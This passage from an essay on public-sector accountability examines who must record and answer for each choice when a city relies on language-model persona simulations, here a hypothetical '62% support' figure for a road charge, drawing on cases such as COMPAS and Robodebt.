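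### Explicit models and an official's intuition

Advocates of simulation can argue that officials' unaided judgment is often less accountable. Mulgan (2026) writes in *Knowledge Twins* that everything governments do rests on implicit or explicit models of how the world works, and that ministries should set theirs out for everyone to examine. Caputo points out that human officials' reasoning is also hard to see, and that the reasons they write down may not be the real ones. A director who feels that residents will eventually accept the charge has no prompts or profiles to publish. If she uses a simulation, a councillor can ask the supplier to rerun it with a lower charge.

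This argument is strong for a model like Nagano's, whose links anyone could dispute. It is weaker for personas, because nobody has written down how the language model gets from a profile to an opinion. When a director relies on her own judgement, a councillor can at least ask which residents she has talked to. People may also challenge "I think most residents will accept it" more readily than a figure like "62%". A simulation makes the decision easier to question if the city publishes the prompts, profiles and test results. Otherwise, it probably makes the decision harder to question.

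### The road charge, actor by actor

The table applies to a case where the council demands an account after the newspaper's poll. The last column gives the basis for the duty to keep the record. "Law" means a court can enforce the duty in at least some places, "guidance" means official advice such as the Aqua Book, and "proposal" means researchers or commentators have suggested the duty.

| Actor | Choice they controlled | What they should have recorded | Forum | Likely consequence | Status of the duty |
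|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Language model, profiles, one answer per persona | Model version, prompts, past errors | The department | Partial refund or lost work | Law if the contract includes it; a public report is a proposal |
| Commissioning manager | One price, the wording, no separate results for shift workers | Each choice and the reason for it | The director, then auditors | Internal criticism | Guidance |
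| Analyst | "62% support" on the first page | Where the figure came from, and any warning left out | The manager, then any inquiry | A reprimand, perhaps a harsher one than he deserves | Guidance |
| Independent checker (the city had none) | Whether to pass the figure | Tests and results | The director and auditors | Replacement | Guidance; independence from the commissioner is a proposal |
| Director | Signing before consulting residents | What she read, what she asked and why she relied on it | The elected council | A rejected plan or loss of her post | Law in some places; a receipt is a proposal |
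| Council leader or minister | Approving the plan | What reached them, and their reasons | Council or parliament, then voters | Loss of a vote or of office | Answering is largely convention; recording what reached them is a proposal |

Legal requirements are strictest for the final decision. American federal agencies, for example, must compile a record of the information they considered, the alternatives they evaluated and the reasons for their choice, and courts can review it. Caputo would add to that record a "Model and System Dossier" covering an AI system's role, data, performance, stress tests and monitoring. The choices that produced the 62% came earlier, and for the most part only guidance covers them. A resident's lawyer may therefore be able to get the director's reasons for the decision, but not the manager's reasons for testing only one price.

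A city can close much of this gap without new legislation. Its council can refuse to consider any plan that relies on a simulation unless the record names who made each choice.

### A secret commercial model

The supplier may refuse to reveal how its personas work. American courts have tolerated similar secrecy even when a person's liberty was at stake. In the Wisconsin sentencing case, the company behind the COMPAS risk score did not disclose its method to the court or the defendant, who received six years in prison. Busuioc argues that a public body that buys a secret tool gives up much of its ability to oversee the tool and to explain its own decisions. Although the supplier controls the secret, the director must explain why the city chose to buy on those terms.

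The city can test a simulation's results even if the supplier keeps its workings secret. Journalists at ProPublica found racial disparities in COMPAS by comparing its predictions with what defendants later did, without seeing the code. The city could likewise compare the personas' answers with an old residents' survey. If the supplier's contract forbids such tests, the city shouldn't sign it.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) discusses remote attestation, which uses cryptography to produce an audit trail for software that outsiders can't inspect. For the road charge, such a trail could show that the supplier had run the agreed version of its model on the agreed prompts, but not that the personas represented shift workers fairly or that the director had read the results carefully.

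Busuioc would go further and rule out secret or uninterpretable models for high-stakes decisions about individuals. Simple models with two or three factors predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which used 137. No equally simple persona exists, but surveying residents would give the city a simple alternative.

### A simulation shared by several agencies

Suppose the city's transport department, a health authority and a housing agency all use the same simulated public, which a regional data office maintains. The office discovers that its suburban personas are much too uniform. Each agency may have assumed that one of the others had checked the personas.

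The data office should answer for the model, including its tests, versions and known faults, and each agency should answer for how it used the results. The health authority used the model only to look for confusing sentences in a leaflet, so it can probably leave the leaflet alone. The transport department has to reconsider the charge. Srivastava and Bunge propose that an institution that corrects a model should identify the decisions that relied on it and name someone to review those still in effect. With three agencies involved, this requires a shared list of uses, which the deployment reports proposed by Luo and colleagues could provide.

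Caputo proposes a legal test for when changing an AI system amounts to changing the rule it applies, so that the agency must go through a new procedure. The test would matter little for a figure that officials used once. It would matter more if the city reran the personas every year to set the charge, because a new language model could then raise it without anyone deciding that drivers should pay more.

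The data office may not be the best body to oversee this. It knows the model well, but it wants the agencies to keep using it. Thompson's requirement of independence suggests giving the job to an auditor with access to the office's staff and test results.

### A minister who never saw the caveats

Finally, suppose the road charge is national. The supplier warned in writing that it had not validated the personas, but an analyst cut the warning, and the minister approved the plan without knowing about the warning.

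Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. The minister's ignorance would be deliberate if her office had told staff to keep awkward caveats out of briefings. Negligence is harder to judge. She would be negligent if she should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely, even if she could not have foreseen that this analyst would cut this warning. Anyone who has worked with one-page briefings knows that caveats tend to disappear from them.

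The agency that cleared Scott Morrison over Robodebt asked only whether he had been dishonest, whereas Thompson also asks whether an official was careful enough. The care he expects depends partly on the stakes. A minister can trust the figures when approving a leaflet, but before approving a national charge she should ask how anyone knows that 62% of the public supports it.

A minister can't read every annex, so her department could require briefings to state beside each simulated figure whether anyone has compared the simulation with real people. If she read "not compared" and approved the plan anyway, she couldn't claim that she didn't know. If the analyst left the statement out, he would be the reason she didn't know, but she would still have to explain the plan to parliament, which could decide whether she should keep her job.
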